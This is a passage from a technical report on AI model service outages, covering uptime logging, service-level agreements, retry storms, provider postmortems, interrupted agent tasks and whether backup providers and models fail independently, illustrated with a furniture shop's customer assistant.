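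The shop can avoid most of these problems by keeping its own log. A small program on its server could send the model a fixed question every minute, using the shop's normal account and settings, and record:

- the time, the model and the region, if known;
- the error code, or the time taken to receive the first and last words of the answer;
- whether the answer was usable, for example whether it contained the expected order number;
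- whether an unrelated website was reachable at the same moment, to rule out a fault in the shop's own connection.

The third item matters because a model can return rubbish without reporting an error. Chen and colleagues classified 14.5 per cent of incidents as invalid output, which includes poor answers and faulty content filters. The shop should also decide in advance how slow an answer must be to count as a failure. If customers leave after 20 seconds, an answer that takes 40 seconds is a failure, even though the provider will count it as a success.

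The test should include the shop's connector to its courier, because connectors can fail too. On 12 and 13 November, a fault at Microsoft caused Claude's connector to Microsoft 365 to return errors for many requests for more than 24 hours. The shop should log its customers' real requests as well as the test questions, because the real requests show how many people an outage affected.

### What contracts promise and refund

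A service-level agreement (SLA) is the part of a contract in which the provider promises a minimum availability and sets the compensation for missing it. Providers of ordinary business software usually promise high availability. Atlassian (2026), which sells project-management software, promises 99.9 per cent monthly availability on its Premium plan and 99.95 per cent on its Enterprise plan. In a 30-day month, these allow about 43 and 22 minutes of downtime.

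Some AI customers can get a similar promise. OpenAI promises 99.9 per cent uptime to enterprise customers who buy a fixed amount of capacity on one model in advance, for at least 30 days. Anthropic used to sell a comparable option called Priority Tier, which "targets 99.5 percent uptime", or up to 3.6 hours of downtime a month, though a target is weaker than a promise. A small business that pays per request may want to check whether its plan includes any uptime commitment.

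OpenAI's APIs, at 99.94 per cent, would on average have met a 99.9 per cent promise in the 90 days to early September. The Claude API, at 99.5 per cent, would have missed it by a wide margin. But an SLA applies to a specific service and usually to a calendar month, so a 90-day average can't show whether a particular customer is owed money.

The credit is small in any case. If the availability of Azure's OpenAI service falls below 99.9 per cent in a month, Microsoft credits the customer with 10 per cent of the month's charge, according to Redress Compliance (2026), a consultancy that helps companies negotiate software contracts. Suppose the shop pays $300 a month and loses the service for three hours. Availability for the month falls to 99.58 per cent and the shop gets $30 back, however many sales it lost. Slow answers don't count towards this credit, because the availability promise covers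 only whether the service answered.

Customers generally have to claim service credits themselves. Atlassian, for example, requires a request within 15 days of the end of the month. Redress Compliance reports that most claims under the Azure agreement fail because the customer has no records that prove the breach. The consultancy has an interest in making contracts sound difficult, but keeping such records takes little extra work for a customer that already has a log.

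A gateway's SLA may exclude the failures that customers worry about most. CometAPI resells access to many models, and its *SLA & Service Availability* counts downtime only when its own gateway fails for at least five minutes in a row. Disruptions at the model providers don't count, so a shop that used Claude through CometAPI would have no claim under that SLA if Claude itself went down.

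## Tracing how an outage spreads into applications

A provider's status page may list an incident as slow responses from one model while a business that uses the model loses its whole website. How far the fault spreads depends largely on what the business's software does while it waits for the model's response.

### One slow request at the furniture shop

On the first day of a sale, the shop's customers ask the assistant 30 questions a minute. The shop's web server has 40 worker processes, each of which handles one request at a time. These workers also serve the product pages, the checkout and the form for uploading photographs of damage. A worker that receives a question looks up the order in the database, sends the question to the model API and waits for the answer. This normally takes four seconds, so the assistant keeps about two workers busy (0.5 questions a second × 4 seconds).

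At 14:00, the provider's servers slow almost to a stop without returning an error.

1. The first worker waits 30 seconds, reaches its timeout (the longest it may wait) and abandons the attempt.
2. It retries twice, with the same result. One question now occupies a worker for 90 seconds instead of four.
3. A new question takes another worker every two seconds, so after 80 seconds all 40 are waiting.
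4. Later visitors join a queue, whether they want to ask a question or pay for a sofa. Once the queue is full, the server turns people away.
5. Each waiting worker has kept its database connection open, and the database accepts only 40. The warehouse's packing software uses the same database, can't open a connection and stops printing labels.

The packing software has never used AI. The image model still works, but it receives no photographs because customers can't load the form. Workers start to come free after 90 seconds, but the questions alone, at 0.5 per second, now need 45 workers (0.5 × 90), so the backlog keeps growing.

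An immediate error would have done much less harm, because each worker would have been free again in a fraction of a second. The shop can get some of that benefit with a 10-second timeout and a single retry, which would limit the assistant to about 10 workers (0.5 × 20). It can also cap the number of workers the assistant uses and close the database connection before calling the model. These changes keep the checkout working while the assistant remains down.

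Similar failures happen inside the providers' own systems. Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues analysed the 156 Microsoft incidents further in *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, and report that a stalled group of connections can cause widespread timeouts within minutes. After Microsoft automated the recovery of such connections, the share of one customer's requests that timed out fell from 2.72 per cent in February 2025 to 0.01 per cent in May. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements may have contributed.

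### Retry storms

Retrying makes sense when a fault is brief and affects few requests. In a larger outage, retries add traffic to already overloaded servers, a problem engineers call a retry storm.

Other software may retry as well as the shop's server. Suppose the chat window in the customer's browser makes three attempts. For each of these, the shop's server makes three, and for each of those, the provider's software library makes three. If every attempt fails, one question becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests, and the shop's 30 questions a minute become 810 requests a minute.

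The extra traffic grows as the fault gets worse. If each request independently fails with probability *p*, the average number of requests per question is 1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*²⁶.

| Share of requests that fail | Average requests per question |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 27 |

A provider that was failing half its requests would receive twice its normal traffic if all its customers used such software. The extra traffic could raise the failure rate, which would increase traffic further.

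On 3 February, a faulty configuration change at OpenAI stopped many people from logging in to ChatGPT. Their software kept retrying, and the extra traffic slowed the system that distributes configuration, which engineers needed to fix the fault. Most regions recovered after 51 minutes, but one took almost three hours, according to OpenAI (2026). The company says the retries slowed recovery in that region but does not estimate how much of the delay they caused.

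Software can limit retry storms in several ways:

- Exponential backoff makes each wait longer than the last, for example one second, then two, then four. A small random addition keeps thousands of clients from returning at the same instant.
- A retry budget caps retries as a share of traffic. With a budget of 10 per cent, the shop's 30 questions a minute can never become more than 33 requests.
- A circuit breaker stops sending requests after a set number of failures. After a pause, it lets one trial request through and resumes normal traffic if that succeeds.
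- Load shedding means that an overloaded server rejects some requests at once so that it can complete the others.

ilert's *OpenAI*, an article by a company that sells incident-management software, recommends using all four together. Backoff alone would still leave the shop's workers waiting, while a circuit breaker frees them immediately. It's also worth letting only one layer retry, which reduces the worst case from 27 requests to three.

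A circuit breaker can cause a new failure when it closes again if work has queued up while it was open. At OpenAI, one had paused part of the system that assigns computers to models, while other software kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the breaker was released on 4 March, all the queued changes ran at once and took many inference engines out of service. OpenAI (2026) reports that API customers had errors and delays for about 30 minutes. The shop could cause a similar problem on a smaller scale if it saved unanswered questions during an outage and sent them all when the provider recovered. It should send them gradually and drop questions from customers who have left.

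### Hidden dependencies inside a provider

On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed because of a new monitoring service meant to make them more reliable. OpenAI runs its models on large clusters of computers managed by Kubernetes. The data plane of each cluster runs the models, and the control plane administers the cluster. The monitoring service made every computer send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, which failed in most of the large clusters.

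The models could have run without the control plane for a while, but OpenAI's services relied on it to look up one another's network addresses. Stored copies of the addresses kept everything working for about 20 minutes while the faulty change continued to spread. The test cluster had been too small to reveal the problem.

Engineers identified the cause at 15:16 Pacific time, just as customers began to notice, but they didn't restore every cluster until 19:38. They had to remove the monitoring service through the control plane, which they couldn't access. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes how they reduced the load in several ways until they regained access. Some clusters then remained slow because many services were downloading what they needed at the same time. The shop should check that it can switch off its assistant when all 40 workers are busy, since a switch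 on the website's administration page would have to wait in the queue.

An error message can also point to the wrong cause. On 2 June, a configuration rollout at OpenAI caused an internal service to keep opening connections to a shared system. This overloaded the infrastructure behind several products, including the system that checks whether customers of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have exceeded their request limits. Codex then rejected valid requests with error 429, which means "too many requests" (OpenAI, 2026). A customer who believed the message might have bought a larger allowance, and software that switches to a backup only after a server error might not have switched. If the shop's log shows normal usage and a sudden run of 429 errors, the shop should treat the errors as an outage.

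Spare equipment helps only if it can carry the full load. On 19 July, maintenance by a cloud company disabled one regional copy of the database behind an OpenAI identity service. ChatGPT conversations, voice, files and connectors all depended on that service. The remaining copies in the region couldn't handle the traffic. As requests failed, caches (stores of recent answers) became less useful, which sent more work to the dependent services. Automatic failover moved too little traffic elsewhere, so protective controls began to reject requests. Engineers started redirecting traffic by hand after 38 minutes, and service returned to normal 19 minutes later, according to OpenAI (2026).

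Two days later, another maintenance error disrupted an identity database, with much milder effects. People couldn't log in, but those already logged in could continue, and OpenAI (2026) reports no direct effect on API responses. A dependency map is therefore more useful if it shows whether a service needs the identity system for every request or only at login.

Detailed accounts like these are rare. In *AIDA*, a registry of 5,868 outages and other incidents at 30 providers, Wu (2026) found that 95 per cent of status reports from model developers gave no root cause. Among disruptions to the developers' programming services with a stated cause, 27 per cent came from cloud suppliers, 20 per cent from new software or configuration, and 19 per cent from overload. OpenAI's write-ups may overrepresent faults that are interesting or easy to explain.

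### When an agent stops halfway

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using other software. An outage partway through the task can leave only some of the steps done.

Suppose the furniture shop lets an agent handle damage claims. The agent sends the customer's photograph to the image model, pays the refund, books a courier to collect the table and emails the customer. If the language model becomes unavailable after the payment but before the courier is booked, the customer has both the money and the table. If the agent stops after paying but before recording the payment, it may pay again when restarted.

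Long tasks are also more likely to run into a failure. If each call to a model succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time, a task with 40 calls finishes without an error only 82 per cent of the time (0.995⁴⁰). Real failures come in clusters, so fewer tasks would fail than this calculation suggests, but many would stop at the same time.

Repeating a request for text is usually harmless, but repeating a refund request could pay the customer twice. The shop can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number, called an idempotency key, so that the payment company recognises a repeated request. The agent should also save its progress after every step and, after a restart, check it against the payment company's and courier's records.

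*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes a failure that left automated trading agents with misleading records. From 13 to 25 August, a configuration change prevented their trading engine from carrying out stop-losses, which sell when a price falls to a set level, and take-profits, which sell when it rises to one. Other processes closed 30 positions in the meantime, and when the engine resumed, it recorded outdated stops at their original levels. Leaving out those 30 trades changed one agent's total from a gain of 9.9 percentage points to a loss of 4.7. The fault was in the trading engine, not a model, but an agent that loses its model partway through a task could leave equally unreliable records.

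Agents can also stop when the model is working but another service they depend on fails. On 19 July, a partial outage at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, disrupted Codex tasks for about three hours, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for GitHub-dependent ChatGPT and Codex workflows* (2026).

### Worse answers without an outage

A model service can keep answering on time while its answers get worse. This happened to Claude in August and September 2025, when three faults overlapped. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives an unusually full account.

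| Fault | What went wrong | Models | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting made unsuitable words likely, such as Thai words in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | A bug in the software that prepares code for Google's AI chips sometimes removed the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August; Anthropic reversed the change in stages from 4 September |

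The routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

A low error rate can affect this many people because each of them sends many messages. If each message had an independent 1 per cent chance of being misrouted, about a third of people who sent 40 messages would be affected at least once (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33). In practice, the routing was "sticky", so after one message was misrouted, follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

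The effect on customers also depended on where they bought the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. The corrupted output and the word-selection fault did not affect either cloud.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic has since promised to test quality continuously on the systems that serve customers.

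A second decline followed in spring 2026, affecting Claude Code and two related products but not the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes. The company first lowered the default amount of reasoning, then introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, and later added an instruction to keep answers short. Because of the bug, Claude carried on with tasks while losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. This can be worse than an agent stopping, because the agent keeps acting without that record.

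The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". These reactions come from people angry enough to complain, so they don't show how much worse the average user's work became.

The shop's log would probably not have shown the 2025 routing fault. At one test question a minute, a misrouting rate of 0.8 per cent would affect about 12 tests a day, but the test only checks for an order number, which a degraded model could still get right. To detect such a fault, the shop would need to add harder questions from real conversations, score the answers consistently each week and look for a lasting drop. Even then, a small decline would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

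### Measured effects on users

In a natural experiment, researchers use an event they didn't arrange to compare people's behaviour with and without something. Outages suit this method because they remove an AI service suddenly, usually for reasons unrelated to what any one user is doing.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that US stock trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. An article from their university, SMU in Singapore, reports that volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6 per cent during eight major outages between February and August 2023.

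Two patterns make it more likely that the ChatGPT outages caused the decline. It was larger for companies that had released news just before or during an outage, when investors would have had something to ask about, and for companies with more institutional shareholders that trade often. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes separate research which found that small investors' trades usually moved in line with sentiment readings obtained from AI, and that this pattern disappeared during outages.

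Outages are not fully random, though, because they're more common at busy times, which may also be unusual times for trading. The 2023 figures also come from a period when investors had fewer alternatives to ChatGPT but had built less of their work around it, so today's effect could be smaller or larger.

The most detailed evidence on programming comes from Ethereum, a public blockchain where anyone can see when traders publish new trading programs and when existing programs trade. Wu followed 8,997 accounts over 650 days and compared days when OpenAI or Anthropic had outages to other days, adjusting for weekday and month. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts publishing a new trading program fell by about a third (95 per cent confidence interval: 8 to 51 per cent). It was again about a third below normal two days later, possibly because the outage had delayed work at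 an earlier stage. Over four days, the total was about 15 per cent below normal. Programs already running made the usual number of arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences between markets.

This result is plausible but fragile. The interval for the four-day total runs from a fall of 31 per cent to almost zero. For isolated outages alone, Wu estimated a fall of 17 per cent, with an interval that included no change. On a second blockchain, Base, some measures fell, but the hourly number of new trading programs during all providers' outages did not. Another kind of live trade, the forced sale of borrowers' collateral, was less common during outages, and Wu could not establish why. The blockchain also doesn't show which traders used AI to write their programs.

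An earlier study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), compared GitHub users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain in the week before and the week after Italy banned ChatGPT in spring 2023. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), the study found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' output. Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT, so *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) suggests that the tool may have reduced their performance.

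The Italian result is weak evidence about the effects of an outage today. Many of the GitHub users had probably never used ChatGPT for their work, and those who had could get around the ban by disguising their location. One week may also be too short to see an effect on larger projects. Programmers now give coding agents whole tasks, whereas in early 2023 they mostly asked a chatbot for help.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how people cope without language models, which studies of output can't show. The researchers asked 10 frequent users in South Korea to work without the models for four days and keep a diary. The participants postponed or abandoned some tasks and accepted lower quality in others. They had also become reluctant to ask other people for help, although some found it more useful than a chatbot once they tried. Six of the 10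 were students, and all had agreed to the break in advance, so a sudden outage at a business might be more disruptive.

The most relevant result for the furniture shop comes from a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), which Wu cites. Support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, presumably because they had learned from its suggestions. A shop whose staff answer customers with the help of AI might therefore get through an outage fairly well. But if the assistant answers customers by itself, the shop may have no staff with that experience.

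## Testing whether two providers are independent

The furniture shop can sign up with a second model provider, but this helps only if the second usually works when the first is down. The main danger is a common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes two or more seemingly separate components fail.

### How much a small overlap matters

Suppose the shop has two providers, each down 1 per cent of the time, or 87.6 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 0.9 hours a year. Now suppose a tenth of each provider's downtime has a cause that stops them both. Reliability engineers use a formula called the beta-factor model:

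share of time both are down = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

Here *q* is the share of time each provider is down, and β is the fraction of that downtime with a shared cause. The first term gives 8.8 hours a year and the second 0.7, for a total of 9.5. Joint downtime is more than ten times as long as before, even though nine-tenths of each provider's downtime is independent.

| Shared part of each provider's downtime (β) | Hours a year with both down |
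|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| 1% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 9.5 |
| 30% | 26.7 |
| All | 87.6 |

A third provider hardly helps if the shared cause stops it too. With β at 10 per cent, it would remove the 0.7 hours of coincidental overlap but leave the 8.8 hours due to the shared cause. The shop would do better to look for a second provider that has less in common with the first.

Real providers are not equally reliable. If *s* is the share of time when a common cause stops both, the formula becomes:

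share of time both are down = *s* + (*q*₁ − *s*)(*q*₂ − *s*)

In the 90 days to early September 2026, the Claude API was down 0.5 per cent of the time and OpenAI's APIs 0.06 per cent. At those rates, both would be down at the same time for 1.6 minutes a year if their failures were independent. If a tenth of OpenAI's downtime came from failures that also stopped Claude, both would be down for about 33 minutes a year. The 1.6-minute estimate could be up to 11 times too low, because both downtime figures may count partial outages at only 0.3 of their length, and multiplying the figures applies that discount twice.

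### Outages on the same day

Chu and colleagues tested whether real providers fail together by counting, for each pair of services, the days on which both had an outage, using status pages up to August 2024. The table compares their counts with the number of shared outage days expected by chance, given that ChatGPT had an outage on about 11 per cent of days and OpenAI's API on about 7 per cent.

| Anthropic service | Days with an outage | ChatGPT also had one | Expected by chance | OpenAI's API also had one | Expected by chance |
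|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | 25 | 5 | 2.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Claude chatbot | 29 | 7 | 3.2 | 3 | 2.1 |

Chu and colleagues concluded that outages were not correlated between providers, and that customers could therefore use one provider as a backup for the other. The counts for the two APIs are consistent with this conclusion, but those for ChatGPT support it less well. ChatGPT failed on 20 per cent of the days when Anthropic's API failed, almost double ChatGPT's usual rate.

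Five shared days out of 25 are too few to show whether the services are independent. If they were, five or more shared days would still occur about 14 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 7 to 41 per cent, so the data are compatible with either no correlation or a strong one. Seven shared days for the chatbot would occur by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. But the chatbot and Anthropic's API had 24 outage days in common, so the two results rest largely on the same evidence, and anyone who compares a dozen pairs of services will often find one such result by chance. The API figures are just as uncertain in the other direction, since one shared day out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to 20 per cent, nearly three times the usual rate for OpenAI's API.

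Part of the excess probably arises because both companies have more outages on weekdays. If every outage fell on a weekday, the expected number of shared days for ChatGPT and Anthropic's API would rise from 2.8 to 3.9. The two outage records also cover different periods, because Anthropic's starts five months after ChatGPT's.

Two services can fail on the same day without failing at the same time. Two one-hour outages that start at random times on the same day overlap in about 8 per cent of cases, or about 23 per cent if both start at random within the same eight working hours. Heavy use at the same hours can therefore make two providers fail together more often even if they share no equipment.

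The data also can't rule out rare, long failures of both providers at once. One eight-hour failure every two years would add an average of four hours a year to their joint downtime, and a study covering 14 months of Anthropic's outages could easily miss it.

Chu and colleagues provide much clearer evidence about two products from the same company. About 72 per cent of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services in the study, while 8 per cent of OpenAI's affected all four of its services. OpenAI's API had an outage on 49 per cent of the days when ChatGPT had one. A shop has almost no backup if its staff plan to paste customers' questions into the Claude chatbot when the Claude API fails.

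### Shared clouds and delivery networks

Three failures in 2025 show how a problem at an infrastructure company can affect AI services. All three began with routine work or automation, and none involved a model.

On 12 June 2025, the system that checks requests to Google Cloud's services crashed around the world. According to Google's incident report, engineers had added code two weeks earlier that couldn't handle blank fields, and a policy change containing blank fields then spread to every region within seconds. Cloudflare, which runs a large content delivery network, kept some of its data on Google's cloud, so several of its services also failed. OpenAI reported problems with some ways of logging in. A company could therefore be affected by the fault at Google without being a Google customer.

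On 20 October 2025, Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia, where Common Crawl stores its archive, failed. According to Amazon, two automated processes that update network addresses interfered with each other and left the address of a widely used database blank. The AI search engine Perplexity went down, and its chief executive blamed Amazon.

The third failure is the clearest case of one cause affecting both leading providers. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare doubled the size of a file that the company uses to recognise automated visitors. The file exceeded a fixed limit in the software that carries customers' traffic, and the software crashed. Many people couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude for about three hours, although the models were unaffected. If the reply headers show that both providers use Cloudflare, the shop should count it as a shared dependency.

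A cloud failure can also last much longer than a typical outage. On 23 July 2026, routine network maintenance at a company that supplies OpenAI's infrastructure affected more devices than intended and cut traffic in and out of one region. ChatGPT, the API and Codex began returning errors at 7:44 Pacific time. Service first recovered at 11:16, but the supplier's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic then dropped legitimate traffic in other regions. OpenAI said the last services recovered at about 14:26. A backup provider that depended on the same supplier's network might have failed at the same time.

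Two providers that use the same cloud company don't always fail together. Chu and colleagues note that Anthropic and Character.AI both relied on Google Cloud, yet Character.AI had no outage on any of the 25 days when Anthropic's API did. Two customers of one cloud may use different regions, and many of their outages start in their own software. The cloud region therefore matters as much as the cloud company, and the shop's provider declined to name its region.

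### Three failures on 3 September 2026

On Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within 80 minutes of one another. Grok is the chatbot and model made by SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI arm. The table uses the companies' status pages and statements, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and WIRED. All times are Pacific.

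| | Start | End | What failed | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | Chatbot, API, Claude Code and Cowork, for some models | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 | Web and mobile apps, Grok on X, APIs in two US regions | An outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | First fix at 8:17, then more errors | Access for some users on several platforms | A "routing error" |

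ITPro reports that OpenAI's trouble ended at 9:15, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) gives 9:55.

Ticong (2026) aligned the companies' timelines in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and found that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes, which matches the time from the start of OpenAI's routing error to the end of Claude's outage. This figure is probably an upper limit for most people, because OpenAI put in its first fix after 34 minutes and the second period of errors may have affected different users.

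The overlap also mattered less for businesses that use APIs. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* lists 15 affected parts of ChatGPT and four of Codex, but doesn't mention OpenAI's API. If the furniture shop had used the Claude API with OpenAI's API in reserve, its assistant might have kept working. But Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a service notice from Duke University, extended its warning to other applications that rely on OpenAI's models. The university offers both OpenAI and Claude services, and both were disrupted that day.

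Access to several models didn't protect everyone. The coding tool Cursor uses models from several companies, but it had problems that it blamed on Grok and Claude. Google never confirmed a general Gemini outage, despite user complaints. It did report trouble with newly created API keys, so a business that hurriedly opened a Google account that morning might have found that its key didn't work.

#### Looking for a shared cause

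Early suspicion fell on Microsoft's Azure and other cloud or network companies. But Azure, Amazon's cloud and Google Cloud reported no downtime that day, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally. A large failure at any of them is therefore very unlikely, although a smaller fault might not have appeared on their public pages.

A shared computing site could explain two of the three outages. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. After the September outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED and did not say whether Memphis was involved.

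Claude and Grok began to fail seven minutes apart, which suggests a shared cause. At the Claude API's November rate of three incidents in 14 days, the chance that an unrelated Claude incident would start within seven minutes of a given Grok outage is about 1 in 480. This figure exaggerates the evidence, because people notice coincidences and ignore the outages that happen alone. If Grok had 50 outages a year, such a coincidence would occur by chance about once a decade, and more often if both services fail mostly on weekday mornings.

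Together with the lease and the apology, this makes it more likely than not that the Claude and Grok outages had a common cause. But if Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs somewhere else, and the fault would have had to reach machines that the two companies don't share, perhaps through common power or network equipment. Anthropic also rents computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which might explain why only some Claude models failed.

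No similar evidence links ChatGPT to Memphis. OpenAI described a fault of its own, and Xinhua notes that no public information confirms a common cause for the three outages. An assessor whose dependency map recorded Anthropic and SpaceXAI only as separate companies would have rated them independent, even though the public lease gave a reason to doubt it.

### When users move to the provider that still works

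Two providers with nothing in common can still fail together if the first one's customers move to the second and overload it. ITPro reported that some people on X suggested this had happened to ChatGPT on 3 September. The timing fits, because Claude and Grok had been failing for more than an hour when ChatGPT's trouble started. However, ChatGPT's problem was a routing error, which is different from overload. Extra traffic might have exposed the error, but OpenAI hasn't said so. Perplexity, another obvious place for displaced users to go, had no reported problems, according to Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now*.

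The evidence from 4 June 2024 is slightly better. ChatGPT was down from 7:33 to 10:17 Pacific time. Claude and Perplexity failed the same morning but recovered sooner, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Kowatek's *AI apocalypse?* records that Perplexity told visitors on its error page that it was getting a lot of questions and had "reached our capacity". This message is consistent with an influx of displaced users, but Perplexity may show it during any fault.

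ChatGPT and Claude were down together again on 20 April 2026, according to LADbible's *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (2026). All three joint failures came on weekday mornings in California, when demand is high, so ordinary peak load could have contributed to them even without any switching between the services.

The risk that an outage at one provider will overload the other depends on their relative size. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic receives 40 per cent of API spending and Google 21 per cent. If spending reflects traffic and a quarter of Anthropic's customers moved to Google during an outage, Google's load would rise by nearly half (10 ÷ 21). If a quarter of Google's customers moved to Anthropic, Anthropic's load would rise by only 13 per cent. A small provider may therefore be a poor backup for a large one, even if it is normally reliable.

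This danger could grow as more businesses set their software to switch providers automatically. A person may take several minutes to open another chatbot, or may give up, whereas a gateway can redirect thousands of requests in seconds. Data from past outages, when fewer customers had a backup provider, may therefore make the providers look more independent than they would be in the next large outage.

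### Connectors that both providers use

A second model can't help if the failed part is outside both models. The Microsoft fault that disrupted Claude's connector on 12 and 13 November 2026 began in the servers behind Exchange Online, the company's business email service. A process that sets up secure connections became overwhelmed, and the servers stopped handling requests. Microsoft said that traffic had not increased, but fewer servers were available to handle it. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) reports that recovery was slow partly because restarted servers could stop responding again once they received traffic.

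OpenAI and Anthropic both offer connectors that let their models search a customer's Microsoft email and files. OpenAI warned that new connections might not work and that some tools could malfunction. Anthropic reported a fault at an "upstream provider". Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, had trouble loading and reaching emails, calendars and files. An employee using AI to search an Outlook inbox could have tried products from all three companies without success.

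*Microsoft outage drags on for hours, disrupting Outlook, Teams for thousands* (2026) adds that Microsoft had reported an outage of its Azure cloud the month before, which also affected its office software. Using a second AI provider does not reduce a business's exposure to such outages, however often they happen, if the business reaches the same Microsoft data through both providers.

Claude had a separate outage on 13 November, while the Microsoft trouble was still going on. It did not affect the versions of Claude that customers buy through other companies' clouds, so the same model from a different seller would have been a good backup, and the shop wouldn't have had to rewrite its instructions. That backup would not have helped with the broken connector. The shop has the same weakness with its courier, since every model it might switch to would look up parcels in the same tracking system.

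### Models that make the same mistakes

Providers can also be independent in the errors their models make while both are running. This matters if the shop uses a second model to check the first. Suppose each model misjudges 5 per cent of customers' photographs. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong about 2.5 photographs in 1,000. If 40 per cent of each model's errors are shared, the formula for joint downtime gives 21 in 1,000, so the second model catches far fewer mistakes than the shop expects.

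Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using more than 350 models, two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same design shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

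Models from different providers may make the same errors, and one likely reason is that developers train on much of the same web. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found that systems trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same individuals. Results for systems built on the same foundation model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. A second provider's model may therefore add less protection than expected if it was trained on the same data.

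Researchers call the wider problem algorithmic monoculture: many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can do harm even when the shared algorithm is better than what it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms hire from the same group of applicants, and each can rank them with a common algorithm or with its own, less accurate staff. The second firm chooses from the applicants who are left, and a separate ranking gives it a chance to correct mistakes that the common ranking would repeat. Each firm may still prefer the algorithm, even though the two can end up with worse employees overall than if both had used their staff.

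People misjudged by one system may be misjudged by the alternatives too. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial systems for text, images and speech on 11 datasets. They found that every available system failed on some of the same inputs, and that improvements to individual systems rarely made this less common. If all image models mistake a certain wood grain for a crack, a shop that uses one to assess tables will overpay for those with that grain, whichever model it picks.

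Some of the shared "errors" on leaderboards are probably mistakes in the answer key, which is one reason to interpret these results cautiously. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in one widely used test contained an error. Such errors affect accurate models most. If a model scores 90 per cent and half its apparent mistakes are due to a bad key, another accurate model will seem to share them. This could partly explain the finding that better models have more similar errors. Another reason for caution is that hard questions can mislead people in the same way, so a fair comparison would be with two human reviewers, whose mistakes aren't independent either.

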